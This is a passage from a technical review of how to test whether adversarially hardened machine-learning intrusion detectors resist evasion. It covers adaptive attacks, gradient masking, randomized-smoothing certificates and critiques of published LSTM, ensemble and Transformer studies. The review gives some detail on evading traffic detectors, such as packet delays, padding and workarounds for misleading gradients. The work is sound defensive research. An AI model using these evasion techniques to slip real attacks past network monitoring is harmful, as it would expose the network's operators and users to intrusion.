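A few hundred realistic examples are enough for a first trial. The defender can check whether PGD changes the same features in the same direction, then harden one copy of the detector on the realistic examples and another on the PGD examples. If the PGD examples don't improve the detector at that scale, the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that producing more of them won't help.

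## Testing whether a hardened detector is robust

Adversarial training usually teaches a detector to catch the adversarial examples in its training data, so a test has to establish whether new ones still get through. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn that other researchers soon show that most proposed defences are ineffective. They mainly recommend testing with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence, but trying such attacks does not guarantee a sound test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen with well-known techniques.

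Most of this guidance comes from work on images. For an intrusion detector, the procedure becomes:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and can change.
2. Generate new attacks against the hardened detector itself.
3. Include kinds of attack that were absent from its training.
4. Raise the budget until nearly every attack flow evades detection.
5. Repeat the search from random starting points and with methods that need no gradients.
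6. Check that the altered flows are valid traffic.
7. Report false alarms, and results for each type of attack.

Carlini and colleagues caution that an ineffective defence could pass every item on a list like this, so the tester still has to think about how each defence might fail.

### Attacking the new detector

The statement in step 1 has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "Resists adversarial examples" is too vague. A testable version is "An attacker who knows the model's weights and may delay each of their own packets by up to 50 milliseconds can hide fewer than 5% of attack flows." The statement is still too loose if the defender could dismiss any successful attack as outside the rules. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace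 and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

In step 2, the warning sign is that examples computed on the old detector rarely succeed, while new examples of the same size succeed much more often.

The new attack also has to target everything that could raise an alarm. Suppose a system combines a classifier with a separate anomaly check, and either raises an alarm when its score is above zero. Scores of −5 and 1 have a lower sum than −0.1 and −0.1, so a search that minimises the sum would select the first pair, although it triggers an alarm and the second does not. Minimising the larger score avoids the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations in which the attack minimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have failed.

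The new attacks in step 3 have to differ in substance. Carlini and colleagues note that projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method are nearly identical apart from the random start, so using both adds little. A detector trained on small changes to every feature needs to be tested against large changes to a few features and, separately, against inserted packets. If PGD hides 5% of attack flows and the elastic net attack hides 60% for similar effort by the attacker, the detector has probably overfitted to PGD.

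### Checking that the search works

Raising the attack's budget tests its search as well as the detector. With a larger budget, the attack should hide at least as many flows, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. Nasir and colleagues' PGD attack fails the second check, since it damaged both of their hardened models less than the one-step method did.

An attack on images should always succeed if it can change the input without limit, because it can turn the input into an ordinary example of another class. Constraints on traffic can prevent this. An attacker who may only add delay and padding can't turn a one-packet port scan into a web visit, so the success rate may level off below 100% even when the search works properly. To check, the tester can run the same search without the constraints. If nearly every flow then evades detection, the constraints explain the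 earlier limit, but if many are still detected, the search is faulty.

For step 5, Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starting points and suggest doubling the number of search steps. If more flows then evade detection, the first search stopped too early.

Gradient-free methods have less information than gradient methods, so they should normally do worse, and the tester should check this flow by flow. Suppose a gradient search hides 30 of 100 attack flows and a query-based search hides 25, including 10 that the gradient search missed. The true success rate is then at least 40%, and the gradients are probably misleading on those 10 flows. Transfer attacks from an undefended copy of the detector provide a similar check, as does random guessing, for which Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred inputs.

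### When gradients give no information

A failed search establishes only that one method, with one set of settings, found nothing. An invented detector shows how misleading this can be. Its logit falls by 1 for every unit of added delay, and six attack flows have logits of 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.1. The defender then adds a preprocessing step that rounds added delays down to whole units. The Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS), the average distance for the easiest half of the flows, changes as follows:

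| Detector and search | Smallest delays that evade detection | ARS |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5, 3.2, 4.1 | 0.93 |
| Rounding, every delay tried | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.33 |
| Rounding, gradient search | none found | infinite |

Rounding makes the logit flat between whole numbers, so the gradient is zero and the attack's search never moves. The detector therefore gets a perfect robustness score, even though rounding has made it only slightly more robust.

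In this case, the tester can fix the problem by keeping the rounding when computing the logit and ignoring it when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. The search then uses a slope of −1 and finds all six evasions.

The cause is harder to spot when it lies inside the network. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then make the network's output jump, which destroys the useful gradient information. Carlini and colleagues note that a weak form of adversarial training can accidentally have a similar effect.

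Before accepting an infinite ARS, a tester should therefore check how far the search moved the flows it failed to disguise. The detector may be robust to the permitted changes if those flows reached the limits and the detector still flagged them, but the score is meaningless if they hardly moved.

### Valid traffic and false alarms

Invalid traffic can make a test overstate the danger when the successful examples contain impossible values. It can also make the detector look more robust than it is, because the detector may catch altered flows by their impossible values, whereas a real attacker would send valid packets. For step 6, the tester should recompute the features from modified packets wherever possible and confirm that the attack still works.

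The cost of false alarms depends on the volume of harmless traffic. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows and 100 attack flows a day, and hardening has these effects:

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms per day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Attack flows caught | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 7.4% | 3.1% |

The detector catches 15 more attack flows but raises 2,000 more false alarms. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take analysts 167 hours a day.

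With a lower alarm threshold, the old detector might also have caught 95 attacks. A fair test therefore compares both detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

Averages over attack types can hide equally large differences. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, similar changes lowered the F1 score by up to 78% for reconnaissance attacks and by as little as 0.04% for password guessing. Results for an attack type are also unreliable when the test set contains few flows of it. That study's test set had one flow of ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on a local network, so the detection rate could only be 0% or 100%. Even if none of the 11 Heartbleed flows in the cleaned CIC-IDS-2017 data evaded detection, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

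### Eight attacks on one substitute

Alatawi, who transferred eight attacks from one neural network to other detectors, also tested defences, and reported one of the largest improvements in this literature. The study used 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several datasets, and fifteen detectors. The table shows how often the detectors labelled altered attacks as normal:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
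|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Ensembles of ordinary models | 52% to 60% |
| Single models with adversarial training | 25% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 3% |

The paper's abstract gives the starting evasion rate as 41%, but the other results support 56%. On average, the undefended detectors caught 87% of the unaltered attacks and 67% of all attacks, altered and unaltered. Given the number of each in the test data, about 55% of the altered attacks must have evaded detection.

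The defended models learned three labels: normal, attack and adversarial. The adversarial examples for both training and testing came from the same eight methods, computed on the same substitute network. The final ensemble of LightGBM decision-tree models let through none of the examples from seven methods and 27% of those from zeroth order optimisation (ZOO). ZOO therefore accounts for the entire 3% that the ensemble still let through on average.

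The experiment is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognise the output of known attack programs. It also suggests that combining ordinary models is much less effective than adversarial training, since PGD examples succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary ensembles. The final ensemble should help against an intruder who runs one of the eight methods in much the same way on a similar substitute model.

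Alatawi's test against eight attack methods provides little evidence about an intruder who does something else. Alatawi trained a second model to identify which of the eight had produced an example, and it was right 97% of the time. Each method evidently left recognisable traces, and the detector may rely on the same traces. Some of them may be impossible values, because the attacks changed normalised features without keeping them within what real traffic allows. Alatawi says that the results aren't a universal guarantee and leaves unseen attack types to future work.

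Two further tests would be more informative. One is to train the ensemble on adversarial examples from seven of the eight attack methods and test it on examples from the remaining one, holding out each method in turn. The other is to attack the ensemble itself. HopSkipJump, one of the eight methods, can attack decision trees directly because it needs only the detector's predicted labels.

Some of LightGBM's apparent robustness before hardening may come from raising alarms too easily. It had the lowest attack success rate of the fifteen models, but its balanced accuracy of 0.96 and detection rate of 98% imply that it flagged about 6% of benign flows, while the random forest flagged fewer than 1%. The hardened ensemble scored 0.98 for both balanced accuracy and F1, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million benign flows.

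### Two adaptive attacks that hardly worked

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, attacked their own defence. AMDS combines six classifiers with a suspicion score based on three signals: how uncertain the combined prediction is, how much the classifiers disagree, and how far the flow lies from normal benign traffic. They used two adaptive attacks, both with full knowledge of the design, to try to cause a wrong classification while keeping the suspicion score low. The first searched in random directions from benign samples and succeeded 2.1% of the time. The second started from adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, used approximate gradients, and succeeded 4.2% of the time.

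The paper also gives each system's accuracy under ordinary attacks, which makes it possible to judge how strong the adaptive ones were:

| Attack | Accuracy of undefended ensemble | Accuracy of AMDS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| First adaptive attack | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Second adaptive attack | 95.8% | 94.4% |

Neither adaptive attack lowered the suspicion score, although both were designed to. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that an attacker may be unable to lower all three signals and cause a misclassification at the same time. The attacks' search could also have failed, and the rest of the table makes this explanation more likely. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of AMDS more than either adaptive attack did. The adaptive attacks also did little damage to the undefended ensemble, which was 98.3% accurate on unaltered traffic, so their low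 success rate is weak evidence for the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that a new attack can defeat an undefended model before using it to judge a defended one.

Olukola and Rahimi set the suspicion-score threshold to flag 10% of clean validation flows. At that threshold, the score flagged only 5.0% and 3.1% of the examples from the two adaptive attacks. A 10% rate would also produce 100,000 false alarms per million benign flows, although an initial screening stage clears about three-quarters of the traffic before the score is computed. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that testing against two attacks doesn't formally guarantee robustness.

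### What a certificate guarantees

Searches give an upper bound on the smallest change that evades detection, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's classification. If a certificate rules out changes smaller than 0.4 and a search on the same detector succeeds at 0.8, the true minimum is between 0.4 and 0.8.

Randomized smoothing is the usual way to certify large models, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains the first tight proof of its guarantee. The defender adds random noise to a flow many times, classifies every noisy copy and uses the most common label as the verdict. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above 0.5, no change with an L2 size below R can alter the winner:

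R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 1.645 for p = 0.95, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.41. For p = 0.6, the same noise gives a radius of 0.06. The formula describes the worst case, a flat boundary between the labels. If 95% of the noisy copies lie on one side of a flat boundary, the flow has to move 1.645σ to bring that share down to half. With a boundary of any other shape, it has to move at least as far.

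The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so uses a cautious lower estimate. With 200 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote only establishes that p is at least 0.966. The largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 is then 0.46, however robust the detector is.

A CLEVER score also estimates the smallest harmful change without running a particular attack. If a flow's logit is 1.5 and the slope never exceeds 2, an attacker has to move the flow at least 0.75 to change the classification. A proof needs the true maximum slope nearby, whereas CLEVER estimates it from a sample of gradients. If the sample misses a place where the slope is 5, the estimated distance will be too high. In the rounding example, nearly every sampled slope would be zero and the estimated distance would be enormous, so CLEVER can fail in the same way as a gradient attack. *Categorical Robustness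 Assessment* computes its own version without using the model and lists it under "certified robustness metrics", but acknowledges that the scores are not guarantees.

### Certificates for network traffic

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, which suits pixels better than a mixture of durations and packet counts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, adjust the noise for each feature, so the certified region can be wide for some features and narrow for others. They tested the method on Kitsune, on CADE, which looks for traffic unlike any known class, and on ACID, which sorts traffic into known classes. The table gives the average certified radius across features for some of their tests. Incorrectly classified flows count as zero:

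| Detector and traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS | BARS, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, Mirai dataset | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| CADE, denial of service | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| ACID, password guessing | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

The main BARS results use an approximation to the normal distribution function, which is much faster to compute than the exact function. With the exact function, BARS certified smaller regions than ordinary smoothing in six of ten tests. Much of its advantage therefore depends on the approximation, and a defender should check that the guarantee still holds with the approximation. The graphs for Kitsune also cover benign traffic, so the guarantee they report appears to be that small changes won't cause false alarms, which is different from resistance to evasion.

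BARS took about 20 seconds to certify 1,000 Kitsune inputs, compared with almost four hours for a method that analyses the network exhaustively. BARS is therefore fast enough to compare versions of a detector. A version of Kitsune with two autoencoders had an average certified radius of 4.55, while one with 32 averaged 0.46, even though both versions' F1 scores were held at about 0.98.

The certified region covers changes to feature values, and a few inserted packets can move a flow well outside it. This is why *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) can report high success rates against BARS on eight datasets. The altered flows lie beyond the certified distance, so such an attack doesn't disprove the certificate.

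*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by certifying against padding, delays and inserted packets together. The random copies imitate these changes, so the certified region describes actions that an attacker can take. In tests on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets, CertTA gave much stronger guarantees than existing methods. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general theory for inputs that mix continuous and discrete values.

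In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly. The detectors are language models that read a flow's features as text. Models trained without noise were too unstable to certify well and gave correct, certified verdicts on only 14% to 57% of flows in two datasets. Training on noisy copies raised this to between 68% and 100%. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the same training gave at most 24%, and the two models reached 76% and 69% only after Li doubled the number of noisy copies.

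Li's certificates cover changes up to a given L2 size, while the attacks in the companion study limit the change to each feature separately. To cover a change of 0.05 in all 14 controllable features of CIC-IDS-2018, a certificate needs a radius of 0.05 × √14, or 0.19. On the first two datasets, between 55% and 100% of flows were certified to the corresponding radius. A change of 0.15 per feature would need a radius of 0.56, which is too large to certify with 200 copies at σ = 0.25.

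The certificates also assume that every other feature stays fixed. In CIC-IDS-2018 those features include the gaps between packets, so the certificates there don't cover an attacker who delays packets. Padding causes a similar problem, because it raises the byte rate as well as the byte count.

A smoothing certificate applies only to the detector that takes a vote over noisy copies of each flow. A defender who certifies that version but deploys the original, to avoid classifying each flow hundreds of times, has no guarantee. Each certificate also covers only one flow, so certifying 90% of a test set doesn't guarantee the classification of new traffic. If the detector misclassifies an attack as benign, a certificate only proves that small changes to the flow won't change that classification.

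## The evidence on adversarial training for recurrent detectors

Few studies have adversarially trained a recurrent detector and then attacked it again. Their detectors take very different inputs, from individual packets to a row of five statistics, and most of the studies use the same kind of attack for training and testing. The best evidence comes from the packet-reading LSTM described in earlier sections.

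### Retraining on altered packet sequences

Before hardening, the Carlini–Wagner search used by Hartl and colleagues could disguise about 80% of attack flows by lengthening and delaying packets. To harden the LSTM, they ran this loop:

1. Add one altered version of every attack flow to the training data, with the label "attack".
2. Train the LSTM on the enlarged data for ten epochs.
3. Take ten gradient steps on every altered flow, against the new version of the LSTM.
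4. Return to step 2.

Altering the flows took as many backward passes as training the network, so hardening took roughly twice as much computation as training alone, compared with eleven times for adversarial training with ten PGD steps per update. The drawback is that each altered flow stays the same for ten epochs while the LSTM learns to recognise it. A flow gets only about five updates in 50 epochs.

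On UNSW-NB15, the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS) rose gradually during training. On both datasets, the search soon failed to alter a significant number of flows in most attack categories. Hartl and colleagues conclude that an intruder would eventually have to change an attack so much that it became impractical.

This is better evidence than most, because the search targeted the LSTM as it changed during training and followed rules about what an attacker can do to packets. It also used the logit, which still gives a useful gradient when the detector is very confident. But Hartl and colleagues used the same search for both training and testing. Because that search is deterministic, they used only one altered version of each attack flow. Random starting points would have produced others, which the hardened LSTM was never trained or tested on.

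The search also needs more effort as the detector improves. In the earlier example, where each unit of delay lowered the logit by 0.5, the penalty weight had to exceed 2. If hardening reduces that drop to 0.05, the weight has to exceed 20. Hartl and colleagues note that a larger weight requires a lower learning rate and proportionally more steps. They don't give the largest weight or the number of steps they used against the hardened LSTM, so a longer search might have disguised some of the flows that appeared safe.

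After 50 epochs, accuracy on ordinary traffic was essentially unchanged. Recall (the share of attacks detected) rose, and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell slightly. Hartl and colleagues attribute both changes to the larger share of attacks in the training data. By their flow counts, adding one altered flow per attack raises that share from about 25% to 40% on CIC-IDS-2017, and from 3.6% to 6.9% on UNSW-NB15.

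That larger share could also account for some of the apparent robustness. If the added flows were exact copies of the originals, the odds that any given flow is an attack would double, and an ideal detector's logit would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. A flow that scored 0.33 before would score 0.5 and trigger an alarm. The attacker would have to lower the logit by an extra 0.69, but the defender could get the same effect without adversarial training by lowering the alarm threshold to 0.33. Giving each original and its altered version half the usual weight in training would remove this effect. Comparing the old and new detectors at the same false-alarm rate would show how much robustness remains.

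Even a slight fall in precision can matter. If precision on UNSW-NB15 fell by two percentage points from the original 78.6% and recall stayed the same, false alarms would rise by about 12%, but overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### When removing features is the better choice

The simpler defence that Hartl and colleagues tried, retraining the LSTM without packet lengths and interarrival times, had two versions. One lost these features in both directions, and the other lost them only for packets travelling from the attacker to the victim. Accuracy per flow fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but accuracy per packet fell further:

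| Lengths and gaps available to the LSTM | Accuracy per packet | Wrong verdicts per million packets |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 99.1% | 9,000 |
| Victim's packets only | 98% | 20,000 |
| Neither direction | 96.7% | 33,000 |

Attackers could not evade either reduced version using the permitted changes, except that a botnet operator, who controls both ends of the connection, could still alter the lengths and gaps that the second version reads. Other attackers might also influence them, for example by requesting a different page to change the size of the server's reply.

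Unlike adversarial training, removing a feature from the detector's input guarantees that no change to that feature, however large, can affect the output. The defender doesn't need to search for adversarial examples to establish this, and it remains true after every retraining.

Removing a feature is therefore the better choice when the attacker can set it freely, the other features carry nearly the same information, and the detector can wait until the flow ends. A detector that reviews finished flows overnight would lose little by ignoring lengths and timings, but one that has to block an attack after the first few packets would lose more, because lengths and timings matter most at that stage. Adversarial training lets such a detector keep using them.

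Removing only interarrival time had no measurable effect on the LSTM's per-flow accuracy, so a defender could also remove that feature and use adversarial training only against longer packets. Hartl and colleagues didn't report testing this combination.

Removing some features can make the detector depend more on others that an attacker controls. For example, a client can usually choose its source port, but the experiment didn't let the attack change ports.

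*Implementing an Intrusion Detection System in Internet of Things Resource-Constraint Environment* (Evwiekpaefe, Saidu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for using fewer features. It compares two recurrent detectors on UNSW-NB15, neither of them adversarially trained. One was a 64-unit GRU that received only the features ranked highest by XGBoost, a decision-tree method. The other was a larger LSTM that received every feature and used attention, which weights some steps in a sequence more than others. Under PGD with a budget of 0.10, 58% of malicious records evaded the LSTM, but fewer than 30% evaded the GRU.

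When each feature's change is limited, an attacker has less total influence if there are fewer features, which may explain part of the difference. But the two networks also differed in type and size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of removing features. XGBoost selected features only by their usefulness in classification, whereas a defender who wants robustness should also consider who controls them.

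### Thirty hardened models

Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, covered far more combinations of architecture, dataset and attack. They trained a feed-forward network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on each of two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, which gave six original models. They then hardened each model separately against each of five attacks: fast gradient sign, the basic iterative method (BIM), PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. This produced 30 hardened models.

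The LSTM detector was 96% accurate on both datasets before any attack. On UNSW-NB15, DeepFool cut its accuracy by almost 85%, while the other four attacks cut it by about half. On NSL-KDD, Carlini–Wagner was the most effective attack, cutting accuracy by 90%.

These falls include false alarms. On NSL-KDD, the LSTM's accuracy, precision and recall were all 96%, which implies about half the test records were attacks. An attacker who altered only malicious records could therefore reduce accuracy to about 50% at worst. A 90% fall means the experiment also altered normal records and made the detector flag them.

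Abou Khamis and Matrawy then tested each hardened model on new examples from the attack used to train it. Accuracy improved across the three architectures. The weakest results for the LSTM were on UNSW-NB15, where the versions trained on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner resisted new examples less well than those trained on the other three attacks.

The researchers say this fits the nature of the two methods, and there is a more specific reason to expect it. A detector can learn to resist every change within the fixed budgets of fast gradient sign, BIM and PGD. DeepFool and the standard Carlini–Wagner attack have no fixed budget, so if hardening moves the boundary further away, they can make a larger change. Accuracy then doesn't reflect the added distance. If hardening raises the smallest successful change from 0.2 to 2 for every flow, accuracy under an unlimited attack is still zero, even though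 the attacker has to make a change ten times as large.

The study compares accuracy rather than the size of the modifications, so the lower accuracy for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner doesn't show that those defences were worse. For the same reason, high accuracy under either attack may only mean that the attack's search stopped too early.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reading traffic in sequence, because Abou Khamis and Matrawy reduced each record to five features before passing it to the LSTM. The network therefore received a summary of each flow, not its packets. The table of selected features appears to have its columns swapped. It lists NSL-KDD's "wrong-fragment" and "is-guest" under UNSW-NB15, and UNSW-NB15's "sload" and "dload" under NSL-KDD.

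With the columns corrected, the UNSW-NB15 detector uses the service, the number of bytes from the destination, the overall packet rate, and the data rate in each direction. Two of these five features describe traffic that the victim sends, and the rates depend on bytes, packets and duration. The attacks could alter all five values directly. The results therefore apply to changes in feature values, and most of the altered records probably match no real traffic.

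The test data were also close to the training data. The NSL-KDD experiment used 100,778 records for training and 25,195 for testing, a total that matches the size of the dataset's official training file, about 126,000 records. The official test file contains attack types absent from that training file, so it would have been a harder test of ordinary detection.

A more informative experiment would test all 30 hardened models against all five attacks. It would take 120 more tests and show whether training on one attack protects against the others. Abou Khamis and Matrawy left this question to future work.

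### An LSTM in a car

Li, Lin and Xiong (2020), in *An Adversarial Attack Defending System for Securing In-Vehicle Networks*, hardened an LSTM that takes a real sequence as input, though from a car's CAN bus rather than internet traffic. The detector monitors 20 signals, including steering angle, engine torque and vehicle speed.

Li and colleagues divided about half an hour of normal driving data from a Kia Soul into 1,894 ten-second windows, each starting one second after the previous one. In half the windows, they falsified signals during one randomly chosen second. The LSTM classified windows as containing false data or not with 99.47% accuracy.

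Fast gradient sign reduced the accuracy to 1.58%, and BIM reduced it to 0.53%. Li and colleagues then retrained the LSTM in rounds:

1. Choose 200 training windows at random.
2. Alter them with the chosen attack and add the results to a growing collection.
3. Draw 200 altered windows from the whole collection.
4. Train on these together with the 200 originals.

The collection helps the detector retain what it learned from earlier adversarial examples as new ones arrive. Accuracy stabilised after about 62 rounds against the fast gradient sign method and about 56 against BIM, and the final detector was again about 99% accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that neither attack could reduce its performance any longer.

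Longari and colleagues describe the study as an attack on in-vehicle Ethernet that lowered recall to 2%, which retraining restored to about 98%. The original paper concerns the CAN bus and reports accuracy, not recall. Since about half the windows were normal, an overall accuracy near 1% means the attacks also turned almost every normal window into a false alarm.

The high accuracy before and after hardening may be partly due to the overlap between neighbouring windows, which share nine of their ten seconds. Unless the researchers kept neighbours together when they split the data, the LSTM was trained on most of the driving in the test set. The test set also had only about 190 windows, so 99.47% accuracy means a single mistake. A detector with a true error rate of 2% could achieve that result by luck.

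### A test with unseen attacks

Five years later, two of the same researchers returned to this detector in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025). The team hardened it through adversarial training with either the fast gradient sign method or BIM, then also tested it against DeepFool, which was not used in training. This is the clearest published test of whether a hardened recurrent detector resists an unfamiliar attack.

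They also changed which adversarial examples entered the training collection. The new rule kept an altered window only if the LSTM's confidence in the correct label was below 0.5, so the collection contained only examples that had fooled some version of the detector. The table gives accuracy for each form of training:

| Training examples | No attack | Fast gradient sign | BIM | DeepFool | Modified DeepFool |
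|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 100% | 37% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Fast gradient sign, all | 97.9% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, selected | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| BIM, all | 99.5% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| BIM, selected | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

The rows without selection are strong evidence against judging a detector only on the attack used to train it. The LSTM trained on all BIM examples made one mistake against BIM but misclassified about three-quarters of the windows altered by DeepFool. Fast gradient sign and BIM are so closely related that success against both is little more evidence of robustness than success against one. Li and colleagues' earlier conclusion that retraining had made the LSTM robust was therefore too broad.

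Selecting examples that fooled the detector appears to have solved the problem, plausibly because more of each training batch then consists of examples the LSTM misclassifies. In a random sample of altered windows, the LSTM classifies more examples correctly as it improves, and these have little effect on training.

However, the highest figures are hard to interpret. DeepFool has no distance limit, and Dang and colleagues describe no limit on which signals it could change or by how much. A working search should therefore eventually turn almost any false-data window into one the LSTM classifies as normal. Yet DeepFool left accuracy at 98.9%, or two mistakes in about 190 windows. The search may have run out of its 50 steps, or the detector's predictions may have become so confident that the gradients were no longer useful.

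As a second defence, Dang and colleagues added fast gradient sign and BIM perturbations to the windows at test time to disrupt an attacker's changes. DeepFool goes only 2% past its estimate of the boundary, so even a small later change could push a window back across it. An attacker who knew about this defence could aim further past the boundary. The gap between the selected and unselected rows still suggests that selection helped, but the experiment doesn't show how well the retrained LSTM would do without the added perturbations.

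Dang and colleagues modified DeepFool to suit recurrent networks, where gradients can become extremely large as they pass back through many time steps. They limited each entry of the gradient to between −0.95 and 0.95 and halved every step DeepFool took. The average L2 distance between original and altered inputs fell from 53.7 to 38.7, and both versions succeeded 99% of the time. Halving the steps is a more likely reason for the improvement than limiting the gradient, since shorter steps follow a curved boundary more closely. Dang and colleagues say that very large gradients can make the changes to the input too large, but DeepFool divides by the length of the gradient, so a larger gradient gives a smaller step.

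Neither car study restricted the attack to messages that an intruder could send. Based on the published message counts, a window contains about 20,000 signal values, about 2,000 of them in the second with false data. Even the modified DeepFool attack changed about 6,500 values on average, so it must have altered many of the normal messages before or after the injection. The 20 signals also include a message counter and a checksum, which the receiver uses to detect corrupted messages. A gradient attack does not by itself keep these values correct.

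The hardening experiment would be a much better test of a car's detector if it were repeated with the more realistic attack by Longari and colleagues, which changed only injected messages.

### Newer sequence models

Recent detectors often combine recurrent layers with a Transformer, a network that compares all the items in a sequence directly instead of carrying a memory from one to the next. In *Adversarial robustness evaluation of hybrid CNN-LSTM-transformer NIDS on evolving threats*, González-Ramos, Abril and colleagues (2026) tested a detector with convolutional layers, an LSTM that reads the input in both directions, and a Transformer. They measured its performance under fast gradient sign, PGD and AutoAttack at budgets up to 0.05, and compared the results with those after PGD-based adversarial training.

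These tests are more demanding than those in the car studies because they include AutoAttack. One of its methods searches using only the detector's outputs, so it can find evasions when the gradients are misleading. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of methods, so running it is not an adaptive test. Like Scionis and colleagues, the study recommends reporting results as a curve over many budgets.

On the official split of UNSW-NB15, the hybrid distinguished attacks from benign traffic with 94.20% accuracy and an F1 score of 95.69%. These figures imply that attacks made up at least 64% of the test data, compared with under 4% in the full traffic used by Hartl and colleagues. The false-alarm rate could have been as high as 16%. A defender would need to know the actual false-alarm rate to decide whether either the hybrid or an adversarially trained detector was usable on a real network.

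*ThreatFormer-IDS* (Nayak, 2026) provides a comparison with a detector that has no recurrent layers. The detector is a Transformer that reads windows of consecutive flow records from ToN_IoT, the dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices that Maseno and colleagues also used. Nayak trained it to classify unmodified inputs, classify PGD examples generated for every batch, and reconstruct hidden parts of the input. The training traffic came before the test traffic, which avoids the overlap between training and test windows that probably inflated Maseno and colleagues' results.

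The main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a detector finds attacks without raising false alarms as its threshold varies. A perfect detector scores 1. The budgets are in standard deviations and apply to every feature:

| Budget | LightGBM | Ordinary Transformer | ThreatFormer-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.956 |
| 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.932 |
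| 0.50 | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| 0.75 | 0.741 | 0.792 | 0.872 |
| 1.00 | 0.669 | 0.736 | 0.839 |

ThreatFormer-IDS lost about 12% of its score at the largest budget, while the ordinary Transformer lost 22%. Removing adversarial training from ThreatFormer-IDS slightly lowered its score on unaltered traffic, from 0.956 to 0.950, so the training did not appear to hurt performance there.

We can't tell from these results how much of the robustness came from adversarial training, because Nayak tested the version without it only on unaltered traffic, and the ordinary Transformer lacked both adversarial training and the reconstruction task. Nayak also tested a bidirectional LSTM, which scored 0.938 on unaltered traffic, but left it out of the robustness test. It is therefore unclear whether a recurrent detector would gain as much from the same training.

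The test may also have been weak. Nayak describes the changes as bounded perturbations but doesn't name the method that produced them. On the same dataset, PGD with a budget of only 0.10 cut the accuracy of Maseno and colleagues' undefended LSTM to 33%. Their task had ten classes and they used a different measure, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be surprising for an undefended Transformer to keep a score of 0.736 against a strong attack with ten times that budget.

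The results for unaltered traffic also contain an error. ThreatFormer-IDS reportedly catches 91% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its false-alarm rate when it catches 95% of attacks is listed as 0.49. If that means 0.49%, the detector should catch at least 95% of attacks at a 1% rate. If it means 49%, the same column gives another model an impossible rate of 162%. At least one of the two columns must be wrong, and these are the figures that would show whether hardening increased false alarms.

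### The missing adaptive test

There appears to be no published adaptive attack on an adversarially trained recurrent intrusion detector. Hartl and colleagues came closest, because they recomputed their attack as the LSTM changed. Dang and colleagues tested attack methods that were absent from training, but these did not account for the perturbations that the defence adds at test time.

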